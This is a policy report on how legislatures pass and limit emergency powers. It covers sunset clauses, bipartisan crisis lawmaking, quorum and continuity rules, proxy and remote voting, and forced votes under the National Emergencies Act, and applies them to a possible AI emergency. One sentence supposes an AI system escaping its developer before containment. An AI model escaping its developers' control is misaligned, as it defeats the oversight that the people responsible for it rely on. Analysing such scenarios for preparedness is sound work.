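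| Protect America Act 2007 | Six months | FISA Amendments Act 2008, to the end of 2012 | Protection of companies from lawsuits over past help | Court orders to target Americans abroad |
| Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 | End of 2016 | Investigatory Powers Act 2016, no end date | Records of internet connections | A judicial commissioner must approve orders |
| Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | None | Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026, transfer powers for two years, extendable | Taking ownership | An independent valuer, and a vote of both Houses on any extension |

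Legislators with more time granted more power and attached more conditions to it, which suggests that haste was not the main cause of broad powers. The hurried laws may have made it easier to expand the powers later, because officials were already using them and could tell Parliament or Congress what they would lose.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a better test, because Congress wrote it slowly and intended it to restrain presidents. Presidents have still declared dozens of emergencies under it. Jimmy Carter declared the first in November 1979, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later. A president can renew an emergency each year with a notice, without a vote in Congress.

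Ordinary legislation can be vague too. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* reports that the Lords committee has criticized governments for seeking broad powers to make policy by regulation, and not only in emergency bills.

### Whether end dates cause real review

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In theory, this forces legislators to reconsider it once they are calmer and know more. But two American studies, John Finn's *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) and Emily Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), argue that sunsets in antiterrorism laws have seldom led to thorough reconsideration.

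The exceptions came when governments could not count on a legislative majority to renew their powers. Canada's antiterrorism law of December 2001 let police arrest people to prevent an attack and let judges compel witnesses to testify, but both powers had a five-year limit. They lapsed after the Canadian House of Commons, where the government had no majority, voted 159 to 124 in February 2007 against extending them. A later government with a majority restored both in 2013. The Protect America Act lapsed when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president, and section 215 of the PATRIOT Act lapsed twice when legislators could not agree. British governments, which usually command a Commons majority, won every renewal of the 1974 act and its successors.

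A sunset clause works best when the executive cannot win the renewal vote on its own. If it can, a fixed limit with no option to renew is stronger, because ministers have to pass a new law to keep the powers. The two-year limit on Britain's temporary COVID-19 powers came close to this, though ministers could extend them by up to six months through regulations.

End dates can also create new emergencies. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, subject to annual renewal. The country's highest court ruled in December 2004 that this breached human rights law. The government wanted a replacement before the power ran out in March, so Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 in 17 days, ending with a sitting of about 36 hours. The human rights group JUSTICE told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that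 the government had created this artificial deadline with its own earlier emergency law.

### What the Lords committee found

The committee did not find that fast-tracked laws are always bad. The Law Society said that rushed legislation "is invariably bad", but when pressed, its representative could name only one act that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. That act banned fighting breeds after several attacks and led to years of litigation over which dogs it covered. Kenneth Baker, who had introduced it, blamed later amendments.

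Some powers passed in haste appear to have gone unused. After the Omagh bombing of 1998, Parliament returned from its summer break and in two days passed a law that let courts treat a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a banned group. A decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no case that had relied on this provision.

Witnesses were more worried about what governments add to urgent bills. John Chilcot, a retired senior official, called the temptation to attach things "from the back pocket" nearly irresistible. The 1998 law also made it a crime to conspire in Britain to commit offences abroad, which the prime minister, Tony Blair, openly described as a long-held plan. Parliament offered little resistance to requests to fast-track bills. JUSTICE's policy director knew of no case in the previous two or three decades in which it had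 refused one.

The committee recommended that fast-tracked laws should normally have a sunset clause, that Parliament should review them within two years, and that ministers should justify the hurry in a statement to the House. The government soon accepted the last recommendation, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010), but it had already told the inquiry that it would judge sunset clauses case by case. During the 2025 steel debate, a member complained that ministers had not answered all the committee's standard questions about fast-tracking (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions* (2025)).

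### Fear, wording and the courts

Fear and haste usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The data retention act followed a court ruling and the steel act followed a failed negotiation, yet both gave ministers broad powers within days. Fear was high in Britain after the 2005 bombings, but the Commons had a few months to consider the government's proposal and cut it by more than two-thirds. These cases suggest that a tight deadline can produce a broad law even without much fear.

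Vague wording can make emergency powers broad regardless of how fast a legislature acts. Britain's 2001 antiterrorism act let the Treasury freeze assets when someone abroad threatened the country's economy, whether or not terrorism was involved. In October 2008 ministers used this power against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank. Parliament had spent a month on the act, and members could have limited the power to terrorism by adding a few words.

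Courts occasionally end a power because the emergency is over. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* discusses two opinions by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes on rent control in Washington after the First World War. Holmes upheld the emergency law in 1921, but wrote in 1924 that such a law could stop being valid once the facts behind it changed. More often, courts act late or governments find a way around them. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against detention under Britain's temporary terrorism act, so the government formally suspended the relevant right and kept the power. The court accepted the suspension in 1993.

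Later reinterpretation of a law is the hardest cause of broad powers to guard against, and it can happen whether or not the law was rushed. Presidents stretched the hurried 2001 authorization of force to cover new groups. Officials justified collecting telephone records in bulk with the word "relevant", which Congress added to the Patriot Act in a slower revision in 2006.

### Which drafting features predict a lasting power

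Most of these laws are well known because something went wrong. Hurried laws that expired quietly attract less attention, so emergency powers probably last less often than these cases suggest. The cases are better evidence about which designs last longest.

How long an emergency power lasts depends most on what happens if the legislature does nothing. The 2001 force authorization and the wartime banking power of 1933 had no end date, and both lasted for decades. An end date does little if the executive can extend it alone, as with the 2008 bank rescue and the emergencies declared under the 1977 act. A renewal vote is a stronger limit if the government could lose it.

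An open-ended description of the emergency also helps a power survive, because a later government can apply it to a new problem. The 1933 law, for example, covered "any other period of national emergency." The steel act, by contrast, had such a specific subject that ministers had to return to Parliament when their plans changed. Its other broad terms, such as the power to do anything the company could do, mattered less to how long it would last.

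Powers are also more likely to last if ending them would disrupt something people have come to rely on, such as sanctions, the detention of prisoners or, in Hungary, fuel price rules. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing transitional rules in advance, as Congress did in 2007 when it let existing surveillance orders continue after the law expired.

An end date on a power does not reverse what the government has already done with it. Britain's power to nationalize steel companies will expire in July 2028 unless Parliament extends it, but British Steel will stay in public ownership until a government decides to sell it.

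## When do divided legislatures pass crisis laws quickly?

Parties that normally block each other tend to cooperate when delay would hurt both within days and neither can easily blame the other for the crisis. A surge of public support for the president helps, but Congress can act without one. In March 2020 the Senate approved $2.2 trillion in relief by 96 votes to 0, although the president's approval rating had risen by only five points. In late 2023 a majority in Congress supported more aid to Ukraine, but it did not become law for another six months.

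### What polarization does to lawmaking

*Divided We Govern* (1991), by the political scientist David Mayhew, lists the landmark laws Congress had passed since 1946, based on what observers thought important at the time and on the later judgments of policy specialists. Congress passed about as many of these laws under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers, as under unified government.

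*Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) also counts the problems Congress failed to address. It takes the issues that were the subject of at least four New York Times editorials during a two-year Congress and calculates the share left unresolved. That share rose over the decades and reached 71 percent in 2011–2012. Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. Divided government also seemed to increase deadlock, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. One newspaper's editorials are an imperfect list of national problems, though the measure does rank the Congress of Lyndon Johnson's Great Society as the most productive since World War II.

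Curry and Lee (2019), in *Non-Party Government*, found that today's more disciplined parties mostly cannot pass laws alone. In every Congress from 1973 to 2016, the laws that went to a recorded vote in the House had the support of more than 71 percent of the minority party on average. Curry and Lee also tracked 254 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2016. The parties got most of what they wanted on 20 percent of them and nothing on 49 percent, and they failed more often as they became more united.

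Binder's finding of growing deadlock and Curry and Lee's finding of lasting cooperation can both be right, because Curry and Lee's voting figures cover only bills that became law. Laws that pass today usually have votes from both parties, but Congress passes laws on fewer major issues than it used to. A president who needs a law granting emergency powers will therefore usually need votes from both parties.

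Binder's data also show that a crisis can unite Congress on the issues it raises without ending deadlock on other issues. In 2001 and 2002, eight of the 35 major issues arose from the September 11 attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It deadlocked on just under half of the other 27.

### The rally effect

Presidents often become more popular during an international crisis. *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (Mueller, 1970) made this "rally-round-the-flag" effect a standard subject of research. Mueller analyzed almost 300 Gallup polls taken between 1945 and January 1969, and separated the effects of international events from those of wars, economic slumps and time in office. He counted an event as a possible rally only if it was international, involved the president directly, and was specific and dramatic.

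After the September 11 attacks, Gallup (2001) compiled a record of earlier rallies. The table lists some of them alongside those of 2001 and 2020.

| Event | Approval before | Approval after | How long the rise lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72% | 84% | 30 weeks |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 61% | 74% | 31 weeks |
| Hostages seized in Iran, 1979 | 38% | 51% | 16 weeks |
| Start of the Gulf War, 1991 | 64% | 82% | 41 weeks |
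| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 51% | 86% | More than two years |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | 44% | 49% | About a month |

*The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (Baum 2002) argues that the people who rally behind a president are mainly independents and supporters of the other party who only mildly disapprove of the president. The president's own supporters mostly approve already. Franklin Roosevelt had fewer people to win over in 1941 than George W. Bush had in 2001, which helps explain why Roosevelt's approval rose less after Pearl Harbor than Bush's did after September 11.

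By 2020, most people who disapproved of Donald Trump did so strongly. Gallup (2020) found that his approval among Democrats rose from 7 to 13 percent in March, but Gallup's April poll (2020) had it back at 7. The disease itself also divided the parties. McMurtry and Cheu's *Political Polarization During Disease Outbreaks* compared 170 polls on 13 outbreaks over nearly 70 years and found that partisan division over COVID-19 was 5 times greater than in earlier outbreaks on one measure and 12 times greater on another.

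Later research suggests that large rallies are unusual. *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) examined all 193 military disputes involving the United States from 1933 to 1992 and found that the average rally after a use of force was too small to distinguish from zero. Rallies were more likely when the White House spoke about the crisis and both parties backed its policy. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) studied 46 disputes in 27 countries and found that on average they made leaders less popular. Most such disputes are much less shocking than the September 11 attacks, which killed thousands of civilians, so these findings do not contradict the evidence from that case.

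Baker and Oneal's result complicates the idea that a public rally pushes the parties together. If party leaders have to agree before the public rallies, the rally can't have caused their agreement. It can still create a backlash against a member who breaks ranks later, as happened to Barbara Lee in 2001.

A rally in public support for the president also does not necessarily lead to a law. The R Street Institute's *Crisis Government* points out that Congress passed no major legislation in response to the Cuban missile crisis. But in 2008, Congress passed the bank rescue at the request of a deeply unpopular president. Members may gain from cooperating even when the president does not gain. After the 2020 relief package, Gallup found that approval of Congress had risen from 22 to 30 percent, its highest level in more than a decade.

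### Five conditions, tested on four laws

The table compares three fast laws with the slow one on Ukraine.

| | Force, 2001 | Bank rescue, 2008 | COVID-19 relief, 2020 | Aid to Ukraine, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days from request to law | 6 | 15 | 10 | 187 |
| Sudden, visible event | Yes | Yes | Yes, over several weeks | No, the invasion was 20 months old |
| Whom people blamed | Foreign terrorists | Banks | Mostly a virus | Russia |
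| Direct benefits in most districts | Few | Few until the Senate added some | Many | Few |
| Cost of delay at home | Fear of another attack | Falling markets | Layoffs and deaths | Little that voters would notice |
| Leaders could deliver a vote | Yes | Not on the first attempt | Yes | Not until April |

A sudden, visible event can push a divided legislature to act. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls sudden, fairly rare and harmful events "focusing events" if the public learns of them at the same time as officials. Officials then cannot keep the problem to themselves, which helps groups that already want a change, especially well-organized ones. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock over who should pay for oil spills. It still took until August 1990, 17 months later, because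 the spill gave Congress no deadline.

**Divided legislatures act faster when a crisis has a common enemy or no one to blame.** In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and a video of the killing led to protests across the country. Divided We Fall's *Congress in Quarantine, the People in the Streets* predicted that Congress would respond weakly to police violence, though it had passed laws on COVID-19 quickly. Congress passed no major police reform. The killing was at least as visible as the epidemic, but the blame fell on American institutions with strong political allies. Anger at the banks similarly slowed the 2008 financial rescue.

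Legislators agree more easily on crisis laws that spend money, because leaders can spread the benefits across most districts, as they did in the 2020 pandemic relief and the second version of the 2008 bank rescue. But Congress authorized force in 2001 without offering districts anything, so members apparently don't need such benefits when they are frightened enough.

Members of a divided legislature have less reason to wait when harm begins immediately and gets worse, as in the financial panic of 2008. A deadline makes a vote likely near the date, but it can also encourage each side to hold out until then. In 2011 Congress came close to letting the government default before it raised the debt limit, and the United States lost its top credit rating for the first time. In October 2013 Congress missed the deadline for funding the government, which partly shut down.

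**It helps when leaders can bargain for their members.** Curry and Lee found that when majority parties pass their priorities, they usually have the endorsement of at least one of the other party's top leaders. Such support is not always enough. The first House vote on the bank rescue failed despite it.

### Six months for aid to Ukraine

Congress acted faster to help Ukraine in 2022 than it did later. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs (SFOPS) Supplemental Funding* lists four emergency aid laws that Congress passed that year, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. By late 2023, the war was no longer new, and Republicans had won control of the House.

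President Joe Biden asked Congress for nearly $24 billion for Ukraine and other international needs on August 10, 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). At the end of September, Congress left Ukraine out of the bill that kept the government open because Republicans wanted money for the southern border, according to RFE/RL's *Path To Passing Ukraine Aid*. On October 20, Biden requested $106 billion, including about $61 billion for Ukraine. The House had no Speaker that day, and Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the Republican who won the post five days later, had voted against a $40 billion aid bill.

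Johnson insisted on new border policies before foreign aid. Senators from both parties spent months negotiating them, and in February 2024 Republicans rejected the deal. Michigan Public's *Congress devolves into chaos over border and national security funding* (2024) describes leading Republicans then calling for aid without the border deal. The Senate removed the border provisions and passed a $95 billion package on February 13. Johnson objected that it did not change border policy, according to KTSA's *Senate approves Ukraine, Israel foreign aid package*.

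The aid to Ukraine already had enough votes to pass. *Will Congress keep Ukraine in the fight?*, published by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, predicted that it would pass easily if House Speaker Mike Johnson allowed an open vote. But the Speaker decides which bills reach the House floor, and Johnson risked losing his job if he defied a small bloc of Republican skeptics. International Crisis Group explained that this bloc had disproportionate influence over him.

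House Speaker Mike Johnson changed his mind and backed Ukraine aid in April 2024. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had warned him that Ukraine's power grid would collapse in about a month, according to The Texas Tribune's *How U.S. Rep. Mike McCaul helped convince Speaker Mike Johnson* (2024). The White House had also given him detailed briefings on the battlefield, Saenz reported in *How the White House convinced Mike Johnson to back Ukraine aid*. Then, in mid-April, Iran directly attacked Israel, which was due to receive money from the same package. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

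The House approved the aid to Ukraine on April 20 by 311 votes to 112. All the votes against came from Republicans, and they outnumbered the Republicans in favor, according to The Fiscal Times. The Senate agreed on April 23, and Biden signed the law the next day. The delay hurt Ukrainians, who could not vote in American elections. By the time the law was signed, Ukraine had suffered months of setbacks and was unlikely to recover immediately, according to an Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2024).

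### Which conditions an AI emergency would meet

If a hostile government used AI to shut down American hospitals or power stations, the attack would meet most of the conditions. The damage would be visible, both parties could blame the same foreign enemy, and each day without a response would hurt voters. Congress would probably act about as fast as it did in 2001 if investigators could identify the attacker quickly.

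A warning from experts would meet far fewer of the conditions for quick passage. In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported several new bipartisan efforts within a week, and Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced models. But Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing before its six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. If a president dismisses a danger, his supporters have little reason to rally, and members of his party take a risk by voting to address it.

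People might also dispute the cause. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, another of Birkland's cases, released little radiation and left no obvious damage outside the plant. Opponents of nuclear power saw a near-disaster, while supporters could argue that the safety systems had worked. People could interpret an AI system's escape in the same two ways if its developer contained it before anyone was hurt.

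If an American company's model caused the harm, Congress would face the problem of blame. The company would have employees, investors and customers in many districts, and perhaps closer allies in one party than in the other. A shutdown order would hurt all of them at once, while its benefit would be preventing a disaster. Congress could reduce the harm by compensating customers, but it would then have to agree on how much to pay as well as on the shutdown power.

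Leaders could prepare for the bargaining. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, privately proposed to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan committee on AI if they took control of the House in 2027, according to Solender. Members who had already worked together on AI could save days in an emergency, but only if their leaders would bring an agreement to a vote.

### The dispute over state AI laws

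Federal AI bills have also been caught up in a dispute over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Supporters want one national standard because they fear companies will face a patchwork of state rules. Opponents don't want states to lose their own protections before Congress has passed any. According to Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, more than 250 state legislators recently opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, while the White House and some of its congressional allies continued to explore proposals to block some of those laws.

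Knapp fears that this dispute will sink bills on testing and oversight that could otherwise pass. He works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both state and federal safety laws, so he has a reason to want the two questions kept apart. But the Ukraine case supports his concern, since aid with majority support was delayed while Congress argued about the border. Preemption may be even harder to set aside because it concerns AI, so a member who raises it during debate on an emergency AI bill can't easily be accused of changing the subject.

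An emergency bill could include a sentence leaving state AI laws as they are. Members who want to preempt those laws might refuse, since a bill that has to pass within days is their best chance to do it. A possible compromise would let a federal emergency order override conflicting state rules only while the order is in force. That would keep companies from receiving contradictory instructions during the crisis, and Congress could decide later whether to preempt state laws permanently.

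## Can a legislature meet and vote if the crisis disrupts it?

Party leaders who agree on a bill may still be unable to pass it if too few members can reach the chamber. Congress can usually gather its members within about two days, but it has no settled way to legislate if an attack leaves much of the House alive but incapacitated. In November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that members voting by proxy do not count as present. Remote voting would save a day or two of travel, but it relies on networks that an AI incident might disable.

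### Who counts toward a quorum

The Constitution requires a majority of each chamber for a quorum, the number of members who must be present to do business. The House interprets this as a majority of the members who are "chosen, sworn, and living". With no vacancies, that is 218 of 435. If the membership falls to 432, the quorum falls to 217, according to the House's *House Practice*.

The quorum therefore falls when members die but not when they are injured. If an attack killed 235 members, the 200 survivors could do business with 101 present. If it hospitalized those 235 members instead, the quorum would still be 218, and the 200 healthy members might be unable to do business.

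Congress could still pass a bill without a quorum if nobody objected, because both chambers presume a quorum until a member questions it. In *Texas v. Bondi*, Judge James Graves (2025) described how the Senate routinely passes measures by unanimous consent with almost nobody in the room. But any member present could stop this by pointing out that there was no quorum, as Thomas Massie tried to do with the 2020 relief act.

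### Replacing members after an attack

On September 11, 2001, Representative Brian Baird, a Washington Democrat, saw the fireball rise from the Pentagon. That evening he began studying what would happen if an attack killed many members of Congress. In his testimony *Continuity of Government* (2022), he told a House committee that Congress was still "woefully and dangerously unprepared".

The Senate could recover fairly quickly from mass deaths, because most states let the governor appoint a temporary senator. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Congressional Representation* (2024) lists five states that require an election instead. House members can be replaced only by election.

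In 2005 Congress passed a law to speed up special elections when many House seats are vacant. If the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, each affected state must hold a special election within 49 days, unless an election for the seat is already due within 75 days. Parties have ten days to choose candidates, and states must send ballots to soldiers and other voters overseas within 15 days. Those ballots count if they arrive within 45 days of being sent, so a close race could stay undecided until 60 days after the announcement.

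Even 49 days would be unusually fast. The Congressional Research Service looked at 110 special House elections since 2002 and found that they took place an average of 136 days after the seat became vacant. Only four met the 49-day standard, and in two of those the member had announced the resignation months ahead. None of the states was under the federal deadline, so states could probably move faster if they had to, but they would have to do it during a disaster.

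No comparable law covers members who are alive but cannot work. Representative Gladys Spellman of Maryland had a cardiac arrest in October 1980 and never regained consciousness. Voters reelected her, and the House declared her seat vacant the following February, when she could not take it up for the new term. Her successor arrived 210 days after she fell ill. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia kept his seat despite being absent for at least 1,580 days before he died in 1946. Expulsion, which takes a two-thirds vote, appears to be the only way to remove a living member mid-term.

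### The Continuity of Government Commission

Two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, set up the private Continuity of Government Commission in 2002 to study these problems. Its first report, *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003), covered Congress. The commission unanimously recommended a constitutional amendment to fill House seats after mass deaths or mass incapacity, according to its later report, *The Continuity of the Presidency*.

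Opponents objected that every House member in history had been elected. Roll Call's opinion article *Continuity Proposal Nothing But a Threat To the Constitution* (2003) called the plan unnecessary and dangerous. Appointees might also change which party held the majority and pass laws that long outlasted their time in office. On June 2, 2004, the House rejected Baird's version of the amendment by 353 votes to 63, according to Rogers (2022). During the Cold War, the Senate had passed similar amendments three times, once by 70 votes to 1, but the House never accepted one.

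The commission reconvened after the Capitol riot of January 2021 and changed its plan. Each member of Congress would confidentially list possible temporary replacements, according to Roll Call's *Torn from the pages of a thriller or disaster planning?* (2022). Shalala (2022), in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, wanted the replacements to take their seats immediately. The lists partly address the objection, since members would presumably choose people who shared their politics, making the majority less likely to change hands.

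Representative Derek Kilmer, another Washington Democrat, introduced a version in March 2024. It required each member to name at least five possible successors and gave the governor ten days to pick one. It applied only when a member died, although the Fordham Law School Rule of Law Clinic (2022) had also recommended a procedure for declaring members incapacitated. The proposal went to committee, and the House had taken no further action by September 2024.

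### A smaller quorum by House rule

In January 2005 the U.S. House of Representatives adopted a rule for mass incapacity, which applies if a catastrophe keeps a majority of members away. The House first holds a quorum call (a roll call to see who is present) lasting more than 72 hours. The Sergeant-at-Arms, the House's chief security officer, then reports on the missing members, and nobody can appeal the Speaker's announcement of that report. The House then holds a second call lasting more than 24 hours. After that, a quorum is a majority of the members who answered the second call, so if 60 answered, 31 could do business.

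These steps take at least four days, longer than Congress needed to authorize force in 2001. The Senate has no similar rule.

The rule's constitutionality is also uncertain. Critics argue that "a Majority of each" chamber means a majority of its seats. The House can answer that it has left dead members out of the count since at least 1906, but the 2005 rule is harder to defend because it also leaves out living members who still hold their seats.

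A member raised the constitutional objection before the House adopted the rule. The Speaker does not decide constitutional questions, so the House voted to go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Procedures in the 109th Congress* (2005). *What's in a House quorum?* (Marquette, 2020) reported that the rule had passed 220 to 195 and that nobody had since used it or challenged it in court.

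### Proxy voting in the House, 2020–2023

In May 2020, because of COVID-19, the U.S. House let absent members vote through a colleague. The absent member signed a letter to the Clerk naming the colleague, who could vote for up to ten absent members. The colleague had to get exact instructions for each vote and announce the absent member's vote in the chamber. The Speaker could allow this for 45 days at a time during the health emergency, and kept extending it until Republicans took control in January 2023.

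The House had little trouble confirming who was voting, because absent members usually knew the member voting for them and could see and correct a wrong vote. It was much worse at checking why members were absent. In February 2021, several Republicans signed letters blaming the epidemic for their absence and then attended a political conference in Florida.

Republican leaders sued over the House's proxy voting rule in 2020, but federal judges in Washington held that courts have no power to review how the House runs its votes. Texas later challenged a law instead of the rule. The law, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, required employers to accommodate pregnant workers. It was part of a $1.7 trillion spending package that the House passed in December 2022 with 226 members taking part by proxy and only about 200 in person. Texas argued that the act did not bind the state as an employer because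 the House had lacked a quorum.

A trial judge agreed with Texas in 2024. In August 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Graves wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not mention physical presence. He reasoned that a quorum is meant to stop a small minority from making laws, and that more than 99 percent of members had taken part. Texas pointed out that the Constitution lets a smaller number of members "compel the Attendance of absent Members", which seems to assume a physical meeting. Graves replied that a House meeting online could compel members to log in.

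Judge Cory Wilson dissented, arguing that the House may decide how to count the members who are present but may not redefine "present." In 1892 the Supreme Court let the House count members who refused to vote, but those members were in the chamber.

On January 14, the Fifth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Texas v. Bondi* (2026) so that the full court could rehear the case. *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the full court sided with Texas 9 to 8 on November 20, in an opinion by Wilson. The ruling immediately affects only Texas's own employees, and the Supreme Court could still overturn it.

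Wilson's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, and Graves came close to conceding this. But that reading leaves the House with few options when members cannot gather. In dissent, Wilson treated voting and counting a quorum as separate questions, so the House might still be able to accept proxy votes from a few sick or stranded members, but only while 218 members are in the room.

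The ruling also gives companies a way to challenge an emergency law in court. If Congress voted remotely to create a power to shut down AI models, a developer that received a shutdown order could argue that the law had never passed. Courts normally accept the signatures of the presiding officers as proof that a bill passed. But all three judges on the 2025 panel agreed that the signatures did not protect a law when the official record showed that the quorum depended on proxies.

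### Brazil's phone app and Ukraine's chamber

Brazil's Congress went further than the House and let members vote by phone. The Senate held its first remote sitting on March 20, 2020, and approved a declaration of public calamity that freed the government from its budget targets. The lower house accepted votes only from phones its members had registered. The Senate's app photographed each senator as they voted.

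The technology was a weak point. In July 2022 the lower house's system failed during a vote on a constitutional amendment. The presiding officer, Arthur Lira, suspended the sitting until the next day and asked the federal police to investigate.

Ukraine's parliament kept meeting in person after Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. Within hours of the invasion, members gathered in Kyiv and approved martial law with 300 votes. To vote, a member has to touch a sensor with one hand and press a button with the other. Parliament added the sensors in 2021 because members were pressing absent colleagues' buttons.

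Meeting in person made the Ukrainian parliament's building a target. Parliament stopped announcing sittings in advance and broadcasting them live, so the public could see much less of its work. In November 2024, its leaders canceled a sitting because of warnings about a missile strike. But a remote system would have been vulnerable too. The day before Russia's full-scale invasion, a cyberattack knocked the parliament's website offline.

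### Bringing members back from recess

Most crises will not hurt any members of Congress, but they may begin when members are at home. The House left for its summer recess on July 23, 2025, returned on September 2, and held no votes between September 19 and November 12, a period that included a long government shutdown. It was available to vote during less than three of those 16 weeks. It planned another six-week break for the autumn of 2026, before the midterm elections.

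The Speaker can bring the House back early after consulting the minority leader. The Senate's majority and minority leaders can change the time and place of its next meeting only by acting together. The president can also call both chambers into session, as Lincoln did in 1861. If the Speaker dies or is incapacitated, a member from a list the Speaker has left with the Clerk takes over temporarily. The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer about what happens if everyone on the list is also unavailable.

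Members then need a day or two to travel. On Monday, November 10, 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson told members to start returning to Washington, and they voted on Wednesday evening to end the shutdown. Airlines were cutting flights because of a shortage of air traffic controllers, and some members drove across several states. After the attacks of September 2001, the government grounded civilian flights for two days, but Congress was in session, so most members were already in or near Washington.

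If Washington were unsafe, the House and Senate would need each other's consent to meet elsewhere. In 2003 they gave their leaders standing permission to move both chambers out of the city. The House passed a similar resolution at the start of each later Congress through 2023, but the Senate did not act on any of them.

### When networks fail or carry convincing fakes

An AI incident could disrupt the recall of members and the vote at the same time. Congressional leaders reach members mostly by phone, text and email. If an attack took down those networks, remote voting would stop just when members were hardest to gather. If an attacker instead flooded the networks with fakes, members might hear an imitation of the Speaker's voice ordering them to stay home. Brazil's Senate sensibly used photographs to verify remote voters in 2020, but software can now generate a convincing picture of almost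 anyone.

| Voting method | If networks fail | If fakes are convincing |
|---|---|---|
| US House proxies | Members in the chamber can vote, but absent ones cannot send new instructions | A forged instruction could cast a vote until the absent member noticed |
| Brazil's phone apps | Nobody can vote remotely | Photographs prove little, though registered phones still help if attackers do not control them |
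| Ukraine's chamber | Members can vote once they arrive | Votes are safe, but a false message could keep members away |

An attacker might undermine a law without changing any votes. After a close result, a plausible rumor that some votes were fake would give opponents a reason to reject the law, and investigators might need weeks to disprove the rumor.

In most emergencies, remote voting would save only the day or two that members spend traveling. A single senator's objection can delay a vote longer than that. Remote voting would help much more in an epidemic or a biological attack, when gathering is dangerous but the networks probably still work. If the networks themselves are attacked, Congress would do better to have prepared to meet in person. Members could agree in advance on where to go if they hear nothing, and on how to confirm that a recall is genuine without relying on recognizing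 a voice.

Congress might still want remote voting as a last resort. Members could vote one at a time on live video, where colleagues could question them, and the clerks could publish each vote immediately so that members could report a false one. Once 218 members were in one room, the House could pass the bill again, and the Senate and the president could approve it again. That should remove the quorum objection to orders issued afterwards. Earlier orders would be less secure because courts might disagree about whether Congress can authorize them retroactively, as the justices did over Lincoln's blockade.

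## Which rules can make Congress vote quickly on emergency action?

A resolution may never get a vote, even when members of Congress are in the chamber. A committee can ignore it, the Speaker can leave it off the House schedule, and senators can filibuster it. An expedited procedure removes these obstacles for one kind of measure by setting deadlines for committee and floor action and limiting debate.

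Congress has written rules for forcing quick votes into laws on national emergencies, war and regulation. These rules make it fairly easy to force a vote on ending an emergency, but they are much less effective at ending one. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), ending a national emergency over the president's objection has required a law, which the president can veto. Only one such measure has become law, and the president signed it.

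### How the National Emergencies Act forces a vote

A president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers in many other statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, any member of Congress can introduce a joint resolution to end the emergency. A joint resolution becomes law in the same way as a bill. This kind is also privileged, which means it can come to the floor without the leadership's permission. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes the steps:

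1. The resolution goes to a committee, which has 15 calendar days to report it back, starting the day after it arrives.
2. If a Senate committee misses the deadline, it automatically loses control of the resolution, which is called discharge. In the House, a member has to move to discharge the committee. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and decides by simple majority.
3. The resolution becomes the chamber's pending business, and the chamber must vote within three calendar days. Senators therefore cannot filibuster it, and a simple majority is enough to pass it.
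4. The other chamber follows the same steps, with another 15 days in committee and three on the floor.
5. If the two texts differ, negotiators from both chambers have six days to agree on one, and the chambers have six more to vote on it.

A resolution that used all the time allowed would take 36 days to pass both chambers, or at least 48 if they had to negotiate. The Senate's share is 18 days, slightly more than the 15 that a determined minority can impose on an ordinary bill. But an ordinary bill needs 60 senators to overcome that minority, and it usually needs a majority leader willing to bring it up.

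Congress usually moves faster than the deadlines require. Leaders who expect a vote anyway tend to arrange it themselves, through a special rule in the House or unanimous consent in the Senate. In 2019 the House passed a resolution four days after a member introduced it.

The prospect of a vote may also influence a president. In October 2005 Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution to end an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the declaration 14 days later, one day before the committee's deadline.

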